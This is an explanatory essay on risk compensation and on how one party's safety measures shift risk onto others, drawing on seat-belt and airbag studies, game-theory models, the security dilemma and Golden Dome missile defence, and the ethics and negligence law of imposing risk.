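Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data, during which 21 states moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Primary laws reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. The main estimates again showed no increase in deaths outside the car, and the puzzling 9% was no longer statistically significant. But when Anderson and colleagues weighted states by population, three of four versions of the analysis showed a rise in deaths outside the car after a state moved from secondary to primary enforcement.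 This result deserves some credence because small states have few pedestrian deaths, so their rates vary a lot by chance.

The seat-belt studies therefore don't rule out a small amount of harm to pedestrians, but they make it unlikely that the harm cancels the benefit. The version of the analysis that found the 9% increase also found a 6% fall in occupant deaths. If both effects were real, and there were 5,000 deaths a year outside cars and 35,000 inside, about 440 more third parties would die and about 2,070 fewer occupants, or 0.21 added deaths for each one prevented. Total deaths would still fall by about 1,630, though pedestrians could fairly object to the added risk.

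### Do people restore the same level of risk?

In 1982, the psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim than Peltzman. According to his theory of risk homeostasis, each person has a target level of risk, so a driver whose car becomes safer takes more risk until the danger is back at the target. In Wilde's theory the added risk always cancels the whole safety benefit, whereas in Peltzman's it can be large or small, depending on what drivers gain from taking it.

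In a chapter on driver behaviour published by Science Serving Society, Evans measures how much road users offset a safety improvement by comparing the result engineers would expect if nobody changed how they drove with the actual result. If engineers expect a new guardrail to cut deaths by 10% and deaths fall by only 6%, road users have offset 40% of the benefit. Wilde's theory predicts that they would offset all of it.

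Seat-belt laws allow a rough version of this comparison. In laboratory studies, belts prevent 40 to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers. Average belt use was 31% before the laws. If primary enforcement raised it by 22 percentage points, and each belt cut the wearer's risk of death by 45%, occupant deaths should have fallen by 11 or 12%. They actually fell by 5 to 9%, so between a fifth and a little over half of the expected benefit did not appear.

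Compensation might explain some of that gap, but the gap could also arise without it. Careless drivers are less likely to wear belts, so a law may mostly persuade people who seldom crash, which would save fewer lives even if everyone drove exactly as before. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, but that figure doesn't help separate the two explanations because it doesn't show whether drivers changed their behaviour.

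Wilde's version fits these numbers poorly. If the risk of death always returned to its target, seat-belt laws would not have reduced occupant deaths at all. Drivers whose belts halved their chance of dying in a crash would have had to crash twice as often. If the 22% of drivers who began wearing belts had crashed twice as often, deaths outside the car should have risen by about 22%, more than twice the largest estimate above. Unless researchers can measure the target separately, a defender could explain any result by saying that the target had changed, in this case that the laws had lowered it by making people want to be safer.

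### Racing drivers, airbags and brakes

The clearest example of compensation comes from motor racing. According to Econlib, Pope and Tollison (2010) found that races in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, had more accidents when drivers had better protection. Racing drivers know their equipment well and can win by taking a risk that would save a commuter only a few seconds. Most of the people they endanger are other racing drivers, who have similar protection and chose to race. The study is good evidence that people can respond to protection by taking more risk, but it is little help in estimating how much a commuter's seat belt increases the danger to pedestrians.

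Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) studied the effects of airbags and antilock brakes on ordinary drivers. They argued that most earlier tests had relied on totals for whole states or countries, which mix drivers who have a safety device with drivers who don't. They used data on individual drivers instead, and found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips.

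If so, this is close to full compensation, at least for these two devices. However, few drivers in any sample get hurt, so a real benefit can be too small to detect. An airbag also does nothing to prevent a collision, so we would expect the number of collisions to stay the same if its owner drove as before. The unchanged number is more surprising for antilock brakes, which are meant to help the driver keep control and avoid a crash.

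### A safety improvement that leaves everyone worse off

In all these cases, the driver decides how much care to take, but some of the harm from taking less falls on other people. *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities* (Hoy and Polborn, 2014) shows that, as a result, a free safety improvement can leave everyone worse off, including the people who get it.

In their simplest example, many identical people each choose a level of care, p. Others take an average amount of care, p̄. A person's chance of an accident is:

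a − b × p − (1 − b) × p̄

Here a is the chance if nobody takes any care, and b, between 0 and 1, is how much of the effect of care comes from one's own. An accident costs L, and care costs k × p², since each additional bit of attention is more tiresome than the last. Each person minimises the expected loss plus the cost of care, which gives:

p = bL / 2k

People take less care when b is small, because most of the benefit of care goes to others. They also take less care when accidents are less harmful. A seat belt or a medical treatment that lowers L by 10% makes everyone 10% less careful.

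When L falls by one unit, each person gains an amount equal to the chance of having an accident. A small change in a person's own care makes almost no difference to him, because he had already balanced its cost against its benefit. But everyone else becomes less careful too, and that costs him (1 − b) × p. A small improvement therefore makes everyone worse off if:

a − p < (1 − b) × p

The left side is the chance of an accident when everyone takes the same care, and the right side is how much other people's care lowers that chance. So the danger is greatest where accidents are rare mainly because other people are careful.

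Hoy and Polborn consider a disease whose harm falls from 10 to 9 lost years of healthy life. They set k at 5. In the left half of the table, a is 0.4 and b is 0.3. In the right half, a is 1.2 and b is 1, which means nobody's care affects anyone else.

| | Others' care matters most: L = 10 | L = 9 | Only own care matters: L = 10 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care taken | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
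| Chance of the disease | 10% | 13% | 20% | 30% |
| Expected loss | 1.00 | 1.17 | 2.00 | 2.70 |
| Cost of care | 0.45 | 0.36 | 5.00 | 4.05 |
| Total cost | 1.45 | 1.53 | 7.00 | 6.75 |

On the left, better treatment leaves everyone worse off. On the right, cases of the disease rise by half, but people are still better off because they have given up precautions that were a greater burden than the added illness. So a rise in accidents or illness alone does not show that a safety measure has failed. The outcome depends on whether the people who take fewer precautions also bear the consequences.

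The left half shows that everyone can lose, but not that this is common. In Hoy and Polborn's model, it can happen only if the expected harm from accidents rises by more than people save by taking less care. Seat-belt laws reduced deaths, so belts don't seem to meet this condition. The model also leaves out fines, lawsuits and insurance premiums, which give people reasons to stay careful.

But in the model, everyone gets the improvement. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so any reduction in drivers' care leaves pedestrians worse off, even when the average person benefits.

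### Softening a crash and preventing one

In Hoy and Polborn's model, technology that makes an accident less severe, such as belts, airbags and crash barriers, always gives people a reason to be less careful, because they have less to lose. Technology that makes an accident less likely can make people either more or less careful. Hoy and Polborn think better brakes may make attention more worthwhile, since a driver who spots a hazard in time can do more about it. If drivers do become more attentive, other people benefit from both the better brakes and the extra attention. Rumble strips, which shake a car that drifts off the road, and drowsiness alarms can instead replace a driver's own care, as when someone who trusts the alarm skips a rest.

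Newer driver-assistance systems, such as lane warnings and rear cameras, can add to a driver's own checks or replace them. A camera that shows a child behind the car helps a driver who looks at it, but a driver who relies on a warning sound may stop looking round. It is hard to test which response is more common. People in a simulator know that they can't be hurt, so they have less reason to trade safety for time. Police records mostly cover drivers who have crashed and miss those whom the system helped to avoid a crash.

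Hoy and Polborn conclude that if the government can't observe or control how carefully people drive, buyers spend too much on devices that make crashes less harmful, and a tax on those devices would make society better off. The tax should be higher when a crash would do the buyer more harm. The government should subsidize devices that prevent crashes if they make careful driving more effective, and tax them if they replace careful driving. The case for taxing airbags depends on how strong the evidence is that they make people drive less carefully. If drivers hardly respond, the right tax is close to zero, and taxing airbags would lead to more deaths.

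### What makes the response large or small

Drivers can only respond to protection they know about. They feel their brakes at every stop, but an energy-absorbing steering column does nothing noticeable until a crash. Similarly, thieves can only respond to a tracker they have heard of. But noticing protection isn't enough to make people drive differently. They notice a seat belt every time they fasten it, yet belt laws seem to have changed driving very little.

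This is probably because most drivers have little to gain from taking more risk. A belt reduces the harm from a crash, but the driver still has to pay for a damaged car or a speeding fine, and heavy traffic leaves no way to go faster. The effect on others is easier to see where drivers are allowed to go faster. In Cohen and Einav's data, speed limits of 70 mph or more were associated with about 19% more deaths among people outside the car. Racing drivers gain much more from speed, which is consistent with the extra crashes in NASCAR. The same reasoning would apply to a company that released an AI system more widely because it had become safer.

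The harm also depends on who is exposed to the extra risk. A climber who trusts a better rope and tries a harder route mostly endangers himself, while a driver who feels safe in a heavy pickup endangers people who are much less protected. Sometimes the protection also shields other people. Better antiviral drugs for HIV may lead some people to take fewer precautions, but, as Hoy and Polborn note, they also make the infection harder to pass on. A partner is worse off only if the loss of caution outweighs that benefit.

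## What happens when everyone protects themselves

People harmed by someone else's safety measure often respond by adopting the same measure. A driver who feels threatened by heavy pickups may buy one, and a town may raise its levee because the town across the river did. Their responses can harm the first adopter, so the harm one adopter causes is only part of the measure's effect.

### Two neighbours

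Suppose two neighbours each choose an amount of protection, x. A unit reduces the buyer's own expected harm by a and changes the other person's by d, where a positive d means more harm. Protection costs x²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last. If both start with expected harm H, the first neighbour's total loss is:

H − a × x₁ + d × x₂ + x₁²/2

The first neighbour can't control x₂, so he buys protection until a little more would cost as much as it saves him, which happens at x₁ = a. The second neighbour does the same. But a unit of protection is worth only a − d to the two together, so their combined loss is smallest when each buys a − d, or none if d exceeds a.

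Let a be 4 and d be 3. If only one neighbour protects himself, he buys 4 units, which cut his harm by 16 and cost 8, so he ends up 8 better off. His neighbour suffers 12 more harm. The neighbour then has the same reason to buy 4 units, which make him 8 better off than doing nothing would. Once both have bought protection, each has gained 8 from his own and lost 12 from the other's, so each is 4 worse off than if neither had bought any.

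Both neighbours are safer but worse off. Each removed 16 units of harm from himself and received 12 from the other, so each paid 8 for a net reduction of 4. The protection still looks worthwhile when judged by the external-to-internal ratio, which is 3/4.

Neither gains by giving up his protection alone, because he would then be 12 worse off instead of 4. Each does better by protecting himself whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Companies that race to develop AI may face similar incentives.

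The neighbours could agree to buy 1 unit each, which would leave both 0.5 better off than with no protection. But if one kept to the agreement and the other bought 4 units, the one who broke it would be 5 better off, so they would need some way to check on each other.

If d is −3, each unit also protects the neighbour. Each person still buys 4 units because he ignores this benefit, but the best amount for the pair is 7.

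| Change compared with no protection | d = 3 | d = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| One buys 4 units: the buyer | +8 | +8 |
| One buys 4 units: the neighbour | −12 | +12 |
| Both buy 4 units: each person | −4 | +20 |
| Best equal amount for the pair | 1 unit | 7 units |
| Both buy that amount: each person | +0.5 | +24.5 |

Some of these results depend on the cost function. For any cost that rises smoothly and ever more steeply, people buy too much protection when d is positive and too little when it is negative, but the amounts vary. The point at which mutual protection leaves everyone worse off also varies. With a cost of x²/2, d must be more than half of a, and with a cost of x³/3, it must be more than two thirds of a. For example, if a is 4 and d is 2.5, mutual protection makes each neighbour 2 units worse off with the first cost and a third of a unit better off with the second. If protection comes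 as a single device at a fixed price, people may buy the right amount despite the effect on others.

In *Cooperative and noncooperative protection against transferable and filterable externalities*, Shogren and Crocker (1991) reached the same general conclusion about pollution and similar harms. People who act separately protect themselves too much if protection transfers the harm to someone else, and too little if it filters or dilutes the harm. Shogren and Crocker also found that overprotection gets worse if a more powerful party can act first. That can't happen in the neighbours' model, where each buys 4 units regardless of what the other has done. The effect requires one person's protection to change how much the other's is worth.

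Protection can also make it harder for others to be careful. Dharmapala and Hoffmann (2002), in *Bilateral Accidents with Intrinsically Interdependent Costs of Precaution*, give the example of an SUV. Its driver sits high and sees the traffic well, but the driver of the car behind has to work harder to see past it. Suppose this doubles the car driver's cost of care from x²/2 to x². If a is still 4, he takes 2 units of care instead of 4 and ends up 4 worse off, even if the SUV does him no direct harm.

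### When one person's neglect discourages another

In the neighbours' model, people who protect each other still buy some protection. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) describes situations in which they may buy none. Its main example is an airline deciding whether to screen checked bags for bombs. Screening its own bags doesn't make the airline safe, because a bomb can arrive in a bag transferred from another airline, as happened to Pan Am flight 103 in 1988.

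In their example, two airlines each stand to lose 1,000 if a bomb goes off, and screening costs 95. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of a loss from its own bags and exposes the other airline to a 20% chance of a loss. A second bomb would do no further damage. The table gives one airline's expected cost.

| | The other airline screens | The other airline doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It screens | 95 | 295 |
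| It doesn't screen | 100 | 280 |

An airline saves 5 by screening if the other airline also screens, but loses 15 if the other doesn't. In the second case, a bag from the other airline would have destroyed the plane anyway a fifth of the time, so screening is worth 80 instead of 100, which is less than it costs. If neither airline screens, neither has a reason to start on its own, though each would save 185 if both did. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003), the published version of the paper, finds that over a wide range of costs and risks, identical agents either all invest or all don't.

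The range may be narrower than the example suggests. The 2002 paper defines the 20% as the chance that an airline passes on a dangerous bag once it has accepted one. Since an unscreened airline has only a 10% chance of accepting one, the risk to the other airline should be 2%. Screening would then be worth 98 even to an airline whose partner didn't screen, so both would screen at a price of 95. The logic still holds, but screening would have to cost between 98 and 100 for each airline's decision to depend on the other's.

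The problem is more serious when a single failure can spread to everyone. With the paper's original numbers and ten airlines, screening is worth about 82 to an airline when none of the others screen, because a dangerous bag can reach only one airline. In a network of ten computers, where each infected machine can attack all the others, protecting one machine is worth only about 13, and that value approaches zero as the network grows.

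When neither of two airlines screens bags, a small intervention may be enough to get both to start. A tax of slightly more than 15 on airlines that don't screen would make screening the cheaper choice whatever the other airline did. If one airline commits to screening, the other gains by following. An industry association could also tell its members to refuse transferred bags from airlines that don't screen. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) extend the analysis to agents that differ from one another and work out when a change by some leads the rest to follow.

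### When either person's care would be enough

People may also take too little care because they expect someone else to take it. If two barges are about to collide, either one may be able to prevent it by changing course, and if a swimmer is drowning, either of two bystanders can jump in. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa study accidents of this kind in *Least-Cost Avoidance* (2007). Ideally, the person who can prevent the accident more easily would do so, but in an emergency neither knows how hard it would be for the other.

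Suppose either of two people can prevent an accident that would do 100 units of harm, and each person's cost of preventing it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. If they can't communicate, one of the best rules is for each to act when his own cost is below 50. The accident then happens only when both costs are above 50, which is 25% of the time.

Now suppose a court requires the person who could have prevented an accident at lower cost to pay for it. Someone who does nothing pays only if the other person also does nothing and turns out to have the higher cost. Each person might therefore avoid paying, so he acts only if his cost is below about 38. As a result, accidents happen 38% of the time instead of 25%.

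The increase in accidents is large, but the total expected cost of care and accidents rises only from 50 to about 53, because people also spend less on prevention. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa suggest a fine of 50 for anyone who fails to take care, whether or not an accident follows. People can't avoid such a fine by relying on someone else to take care. The regulator would only have to check whether they took care, not find out what it would have cost them.

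Each airline has more reason to screen when the other does, but when either person's care is enough, each has less reason to be careful if the other already is. Vaccination is like this. Kunreuther and Heal point out that someone surrounded by vaccinated people has little to fear from the disease, so some people will go without the vaccine even if everyone has the same risks and costs. Persuading a few more airlines to screen may therefore lead others to follow, one after another, but persuading a few more people to get vaccinated is likely to make the remaining unvaccinated people less interested.

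### One adopter or everyone

In the neighbours' model, the effect of both protecting themselves is the sum of the effects of each doing so alone. The effects of most real measures don't add up so simply, so we have to judge a measure both when one person adopts it and when everyone does.

A burglar alarm can look bad by the first test and good by the second. Kunreuther and Heal imagine a thief who robs one of several identical houses at random, and an alarm that is visible and always works. Suppose there are ten houses, each with 1,000 to steal, and an alarm costs 95. The first buyer avoids a 10% chance of losing 1,000, which is an expected loss of 100, and so gains 5 after paying for the alarm. But the thief robs one of the other nine houses instead, so their combined expected loss rises by 100 and the alarm prevents no theft. If all ten owners buy alarms, they spend 950 in total and prevent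 a theft of 1,000.

Universal adoption isn't always an improvement, even when it ends the harm completely. If an alarm costs 300, nobody wants to be the first to buy one. But if seven houses already have alarms, each of the other three has a one-in-three chance of losing 1,000, so an alarm is worth 333. All three buy one, and the street ends up spending 3,000 to prevent the theft of 1,000. Nobody wants to remove their alarm, because they would then have the only unprotected house.

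Extra vehicle mass stops helping once both vehicles in a crash have it. A regulator who looked only at one buyer's safety would therefore overestimate how much the whole population could gain from heavier vehicles.

Considering only the case where everyone adopts a measure can also mislead. Pedestrians can't protect themselves by buying a heavier car, and poorer car owners may have to wait years for an immobiliser while thieves turn to their cars. It therefore matters how many people will adopt a measure, how long that will take and who will be left out.

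### The security dilemma

The two neighbours know that neither wants to hurt the other. States often can't be sure of that, so even tanks bought to guard a border can alarm the country on the other side and set off a security dilemma. In his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of this problem depends on two variables.

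The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. One way to judge this is by how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If it is less than a dollar, both states can feel safe at once. If it is more, each must be stronger than the other to feel safe, which is impossible. A large advantage from striking first also matters, because it would tempt a state that expects war to start it.

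The second variable is whether others can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. A fort can't move, so it threatens only those who approach it. A state that wants only safety can build forts and reassure its neighbours. If a state buys bridging equipment for an invasion, its neighbours have some warning.

| | Others can't tell defence from attack | Others can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
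| **Attack has the advantage** | The most dangerous case: peaceful states arm as aggressors would, and may strike first | Peaceful states can signal their aims, but defence is expensive and aggression remains possible |
| **Defence has the advantage** | Arms cause alarm, but states can usually be safe without endangering each other | The safest case: states can defend themselves without alarming others |

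In the neighbours' model, forts have a d close to zero, while weapons that work as well for attack as for defence have a high d. But states act on what they believe about these variables. Before the First World War, many European commanders expected whoever attacked to win quickly, although the weapons of the time favoured the defender. The plans they based on this mistake made war more likely.

Jervis's account also applies only when neither side wants to attack. Restraint may reassure a frightened rival but encourage an aggressive one. Much of the disagreement about any arms programme is about which kind of rival the state faces.

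### Why a shield can look like a threat

Missile defence is a hard case for these categories because it can weaken deterrence, even though an interceptor can only destroy incoming missiles. Nuclear powers rely mainly on deterrence, in which each expects the other not to attack because the victim could retaliate. A shield that blocks retaliation removes its owner's reason for caution.

Suppose country B has 400 warheads, and a surprise attack by country A would destroy 90% of them. B could still retaliate with 40, which should be enough to deter A. If A builds a shield that can stop 40 warheads, the shield would make little difference to an all-out attack by B, since 360 would still get through. But it could stop everything B had left after A struck first. B may therefore see the shield as most useful to a country that plans to attack.

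B can respond by building more warheads. Since only a tenth would survive the surprise attack, it needs another 400 to land 40 again. If B struck first with its whole arsenal, 760 warheads would get through, compared with 400 before A built the shield. B could instead hide its missiles better, so that 80 of the original 400 survived. That would restore its deterrent without adding to the damage it could do. A more dangerous response would be to launch at the first warning of an attack, which would make a false alarm more likely to start a war.

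The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty also banned nationwide defences and space-based systems. The idea was that if each side could count on being able to retaliate, both would have less reason to build more missiles or strike first.

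The choice of sites fits this reasoning. A shield around a missile field helps a country's weapons survive an attack, but it doesn't protect the country's cities, which its rival threatens in order to deter an attack. So it can preserve one side's ability to retaliate without weakening the other's.

The treaty didn't stop the arms race. Both countries added thousands of warheads afterwards, partly by putting several on each missile. They might have built even more if each had also been trying to overwhelm a shield, but we can't know. The United States left the treaty in 2002, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states. Russian and American arsenals kept shrinking for years after that, which counts against the view that any defence will set off a build-up. But Russia also developed new kinds of nuclear weapons that could evade defences, which President Putin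 presented in 2018 as a response to the American withdrawal.

Supporters of missile defence reply that deterrence can fail. The threat of retaliation does nothing to stop a missile launched by accident or without authority, and a shield could save a city. It might also deter a deliberate attack, because an attacker who isn't sure his missiles will get through has less to gain from firing them. A country that can stop a few missiles is also harder to blackmail with a small arsenal.

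War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* estimates the size of such limited attacks. A single missile launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads, while a limited strike by Russia or China to coerce the United States might involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads. A rogue Russian submarine could fire about 100 warheads. Some experts want a shield against attacks of this size and against "ragged retaliation", the weakened response of a country that has already been hit.

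A rival fears that the United States could strike first and then use its missile defenses to stop the retaliation. Interceptors that can stop 60 warheads in a limited strike can also stop 60 that survive an American first strike. The United States can say which purpose it has in mind, but a rival can't tell from the hardware.

According to the article, the interceptors are unlikely to work well in either case. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over roughly seventy years, in 2025 dollars, and hasn't demonstrated that any of its systems can stop even one long-range missile under realistic conditions. Russia and China still have reason to worry about the shield, because they plan their forces years ahead and can't be sure that it will keep failing. Their response depends on how well they fear it might work, so a poor shield could give little protection and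 still provoke a large response.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile attack from any adversary, including Russia and China. The first stage of the programme, known as Golden Dome, now has a more limited goal. In September 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said this stage would defend against attacks by "rogue" nations and "decapitation" strikes, which are surprise attacks on a country's leaders. He expects to complete it by 2028 and a second stage, with newer technology such as directed-energy weapons, by 2035, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

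The first stage of Golden Dome may add little to what already exists. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that it could consist largely of the current ground-based interceptors in Alaska, with shorter-range batteries and extra protection for Washington and the nuclear command. Protecting leaders is also among the less threatening uses of a shield, because it helps a country retaliate after an attack. A rival might still worry that leaders who feel safe would be more willing to strike first.

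The interceptors planned for orbit would be a much larger change. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) describes a constellation that doesn't yet exist. In August, Guetlein announced that twelve contractors had passed the first ground tests, and flight tests are due to start in 2027. The Pentagon has since dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the competition for the control software because of weak results, according to The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The Pentagon also removed two companies from work on launching the interceptors.

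Cost may stop the orbital interceptors before any rival does. Guetlein says the whole programme will cost $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fully carried out Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, and that the orbital interceptors alone could cost more than $700 billion. Guetlein says the office's estimates don't describe what he is building, but the Pentagon refused to brief the office on its plans. He has also said he would abandon the orbital interceptors if they were too expensive. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. The Senate's Republican leader indicated in September that a further $18 billion was unlikely, and the Democrats who take control of Congress in January have questioned whether the programme is necessary.

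Russia and China condemned the plan as destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. They have not agreed to any limits that might slow an arms race. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without an agreed successor (Hilotin, 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*).

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. China has long refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said he saw no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China,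 though he thought the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer. Коммерсантъ's *Рябков* (2026) also reports his view that security no longer depends on nuclear weapons alone, because new types of weapon have appeared.

That same day, Ryabkov stated almost exactly the principle behind the security dilemma when he said that countries can't strengthen their own security at the expense of others. But iDNES.cz's *Rusko chystá pozvání pro Francii, Německo a Británii, chce jednat v Moskvě* makes clear that he was talking about NATO and Europe, not Golden Dome, and that Russia was waging war on Ukraine at the time. A state can use the language of the security dilemma to describe a real fear or to excuse its own aggression.

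This evidence doesn't show how much Golden Dome has changed Russian or Chinese plans. China was already expanding its arsenal before Trump announced the programme, possibly in part because of earlier American defences, and neither country gave the shield as its reason for avoiding talks in November. The Congressional Research Service still treated the Russian and Chinese response as an open question in a report of 4 November. Both countries have time to decide, since the orbital interceptors have yet to fly. But new missiles and submarines take years to build, so they may have to respond before they know whether the shield works.

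## Whether it is acceptable to shift risk, in ethics and in law

A safety measure can reduce total harm, even after everyone has changed their behavior in response, and still leave some people worse off, and those people may never have agreed to it. Economists who use cost-benefit analysis usually think the net gain justifies the measure. Many moral philosophers think that imposing a serious risk on people without their consent needs a stronger justification. Courts and legislatures have not consistently followed either view.

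### Net gains and consent

Cost-benefit analysis adds up a measure's gains and losses in money and approves it if the gains are larger. Geistfeld, in *Reconciling Cost-Benefit Analysis with the Principle That Safety Matters More Than Money*, explains that the winners must gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The winners don't have to pay this compensation, so a measure that is worth $10 to one person and costs another $6 passes even if the second person gets nothing.

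Economists defend this by arguing that the losers would have agreed to the measure if offered compensation, and that the government can correct unfair results through taxes and benefits. But taxes and benefits aren't usually adjusted for how much a particular levee has cost each farmer. Another possible defence is that people who lose from one measure will gain from others, so nearly everyone benefits in the long run. That is less convincing for people who lose every time someone raises a levee because they live on the opposite bank.

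*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, criticises utilitarian reasoning of this kind because it allows a large enough benefit to one person to justify any disadvantage to another. It also objects that such reasoning makes no moral distinction between taking a serious risk for one's own benefit and exposing someone else to that risk for one's own benefit.

The philosopher David McCarthy, whose view Geistfeld summarises, holds that people have a right not to have others impose risks on them. Others may override that right only if the resulting good "sufficiently outweighs" the burden on the person at risk and is appropriately distributed. This condition helps with a problem for theories based on rights. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm is enough to violate someone's rights. If any chance were enough, nobody would be allowed to drive. McCarthy can allow driving because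 its benefits are large and widely shared, but his condition doesn't specify how large a benefit must be.

Geistfeld proposes a rule that, in effect, counts a pedestrian's safety double when a driver puts her at risk. Suppose the driver could remove the risk for $50, and the pedestrian would accept it in return for $30. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't require the precaution. But the pedestrian never receives the $30, and if the driver kills her, damages can't compensate her. Geistfeld would therefore make the driver spend that $30 on safety. Removing the risk is also worth $30 to her, so he should be willing to pay up to $60 and must take the $50 precaution.

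Geistfeld would keep the ordinary test in some cases. If the same precaution protected ten pedestrians, that test would already require the driver to spend up to $300. The ordinary test is also fair when people impose the same risk on each other, as drivers of similar cars do, because each pays for precautions and benefits from the other's. This exception doesn't cover a pickup driver and a pedestrian, because the pedestrian poses almost no danger to the driver.

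He also rejects giving safety absolute priority over money. He cites a calculation that if the United States spent its entire national output on preventing fatal accidents, it would have only $55 million for each life at risk, and nothing left for food or medical care.

He gives extra weight to one person's safety when it conflicts with another's ordinary economic interests. But many risk transfers set one person's safety against another's, and doubling the weight of both would not change which counts for more.

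### A levee that protects a city and floods farms

A hypothetical levee protects a city of 50,000 people and sends floodwater onto farms where 200 people live. Over ten years it prevents five deaths in the city and causes one on the farms, so the external-to-internal ratio is 0.2. If the levee is cheap enough, it easily passes a cost-benefit test.

Each city resident's chance of drowning falls by 1 in 10,000, while each farm resident's rises by 1 in 200, fifty times as much. Someone who accepts McCarthy's view could argue that four fewer deaths don't justify placing so much risk on so few people without their consent.

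City residents could reply that blocking the levee would leave five of them to drown, and they never agreed to that either. The farmers' best answer is that the river threatens the city, whereas the city would be sending the water onto the farmers' land. This argument depends on whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. People who think it is much worse may reject the levee, while those who see no difference will want to build it.

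The disagreement mostly disappears if the city can remove the danger to life on the farms. Suppose it pays the families to move to higher ground and compensates them for lost crops. If they agree, the rights-based objection has little force. Geistfeld's principle then supports the city, because the levee protects its residents' lives and causes only ordinary economic losses on the farms. The levee also passes a cost-benefit test, but it would have passed without the payments.

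The size of the farmers' loss can depend on who has the right to decide. Suppose the levee would bring the city a net benefit of $3 million, and each of 50 farm families could pay at most $20,000 to stop it but would want $100,000 to accept it. If the city has the right to build, the farmers' loss is the $1 million they could pay in total, and the levee passes a cost-benefit test. If the farmers have the right to refuse, their loss is the $5 million they would want in total, and the levee fails the test.

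Geistfeld concludes that cost-benefit analysis can't determine who should have the right in the first place. He thinks the right should belong to the people who would suffer physical harm, because they didn't consent to the risk and don't directly benefit from it.

### When the precaution does the harm

Under negligence law, people who injure others generally have to pay if they failed to take reasonable care. American courts often define reasonable care with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. A person is negligent if:

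B < P × L

Here B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the injury it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only makes the injury less likely, P should be the reduction in probability.

Perry (2023), in *Harmful Precautions*, points out that courts usually count only what a precaution costs the person who would take it. In his example, a bus driver is taking medical staff from a railway station to a hospital at 50 mph. Slowing to 30 mph would cost him $50 and reduce the expected harm to pedestrians by $500, so the usual test requires it. But the delay would also deprive patients of care worth $480, which brings the full cost to $530, more than the benefit. The driver will slow down anyway, because it costs him only $50 and saves him $500 in expected liability.

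Slowing down prevents $500 of harm to pedestrians and adds $480 of harm to patients, which is a ratio of 0.96 by the accounting used for other safety measures. Total harm falls by $20, but slowing down costs the driver $50.

This problem is easy to miss in a lawsuit because the injured pedestrian and the driver appear in court, but the patients don't and may not even know that the bus was late. On one common view, negligence law exists to correct a wrong between the injurer and the victim, so effects on other people are irrelevant. Perry argues that these effects should count because he thinks the test is best justified by its leading people to take the efficient amount of care.

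A few courts have considered this kind of harm:

- In a New Hampshire case, *Cooley*, a power cable fell on a telephone line and caused a noise so loud that it injured a woman on the phone. She argued that the company should have put wire baskets where the lines crossed. The court found that the baskets could have left live cables hanging over the street, where they might have electrocuted people, so the company wasn't negligent.
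- In *Boykin*, a Louisiana case from 1998, a driver hit a pedestrian at a crossing where the light gave her little time to cross. The court accepted that a longer red light would have stopped more traffic and led to more collisions on the highway.
- In *Bernier* (1980), a Massachusetts power company argued that stronger light poles would have protected pedestrians but endangered motorists who hit them. The court rejected this defence, partly because the company had paid little attention to the safety of either group.

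*Bernier* shows how a company could use concern for third parties as an excuse. Perry would count only effects that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen, so a driver who knows he is carrying doctors could use the hospital argument, but an ordinary bus driver couldn't. People can't adjust their behaviour to effects they can't foresee, and without this limit both sides in court could invent unknown passengers to support their case.

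Perry's proposal would make fewer precautions compulsory, but it wouldn't protect everyone made worse off by those that remained compulsory. If the delay cost patients $300 instead of $480, slowing down would cost $350 in total, and the driver would still have to do it. The patients would lose $300 without having agreed to it, and nobody would have to compensate them.

### Why drivers of heavy vehicles don't pay for the extra danger

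The opposite problem is that people may protect themselves in ways that endanger others. White estimated that light trucks cause more fatal crashes than they prevent, and argues that American law gives their drivers little reason to consider the harm to others.

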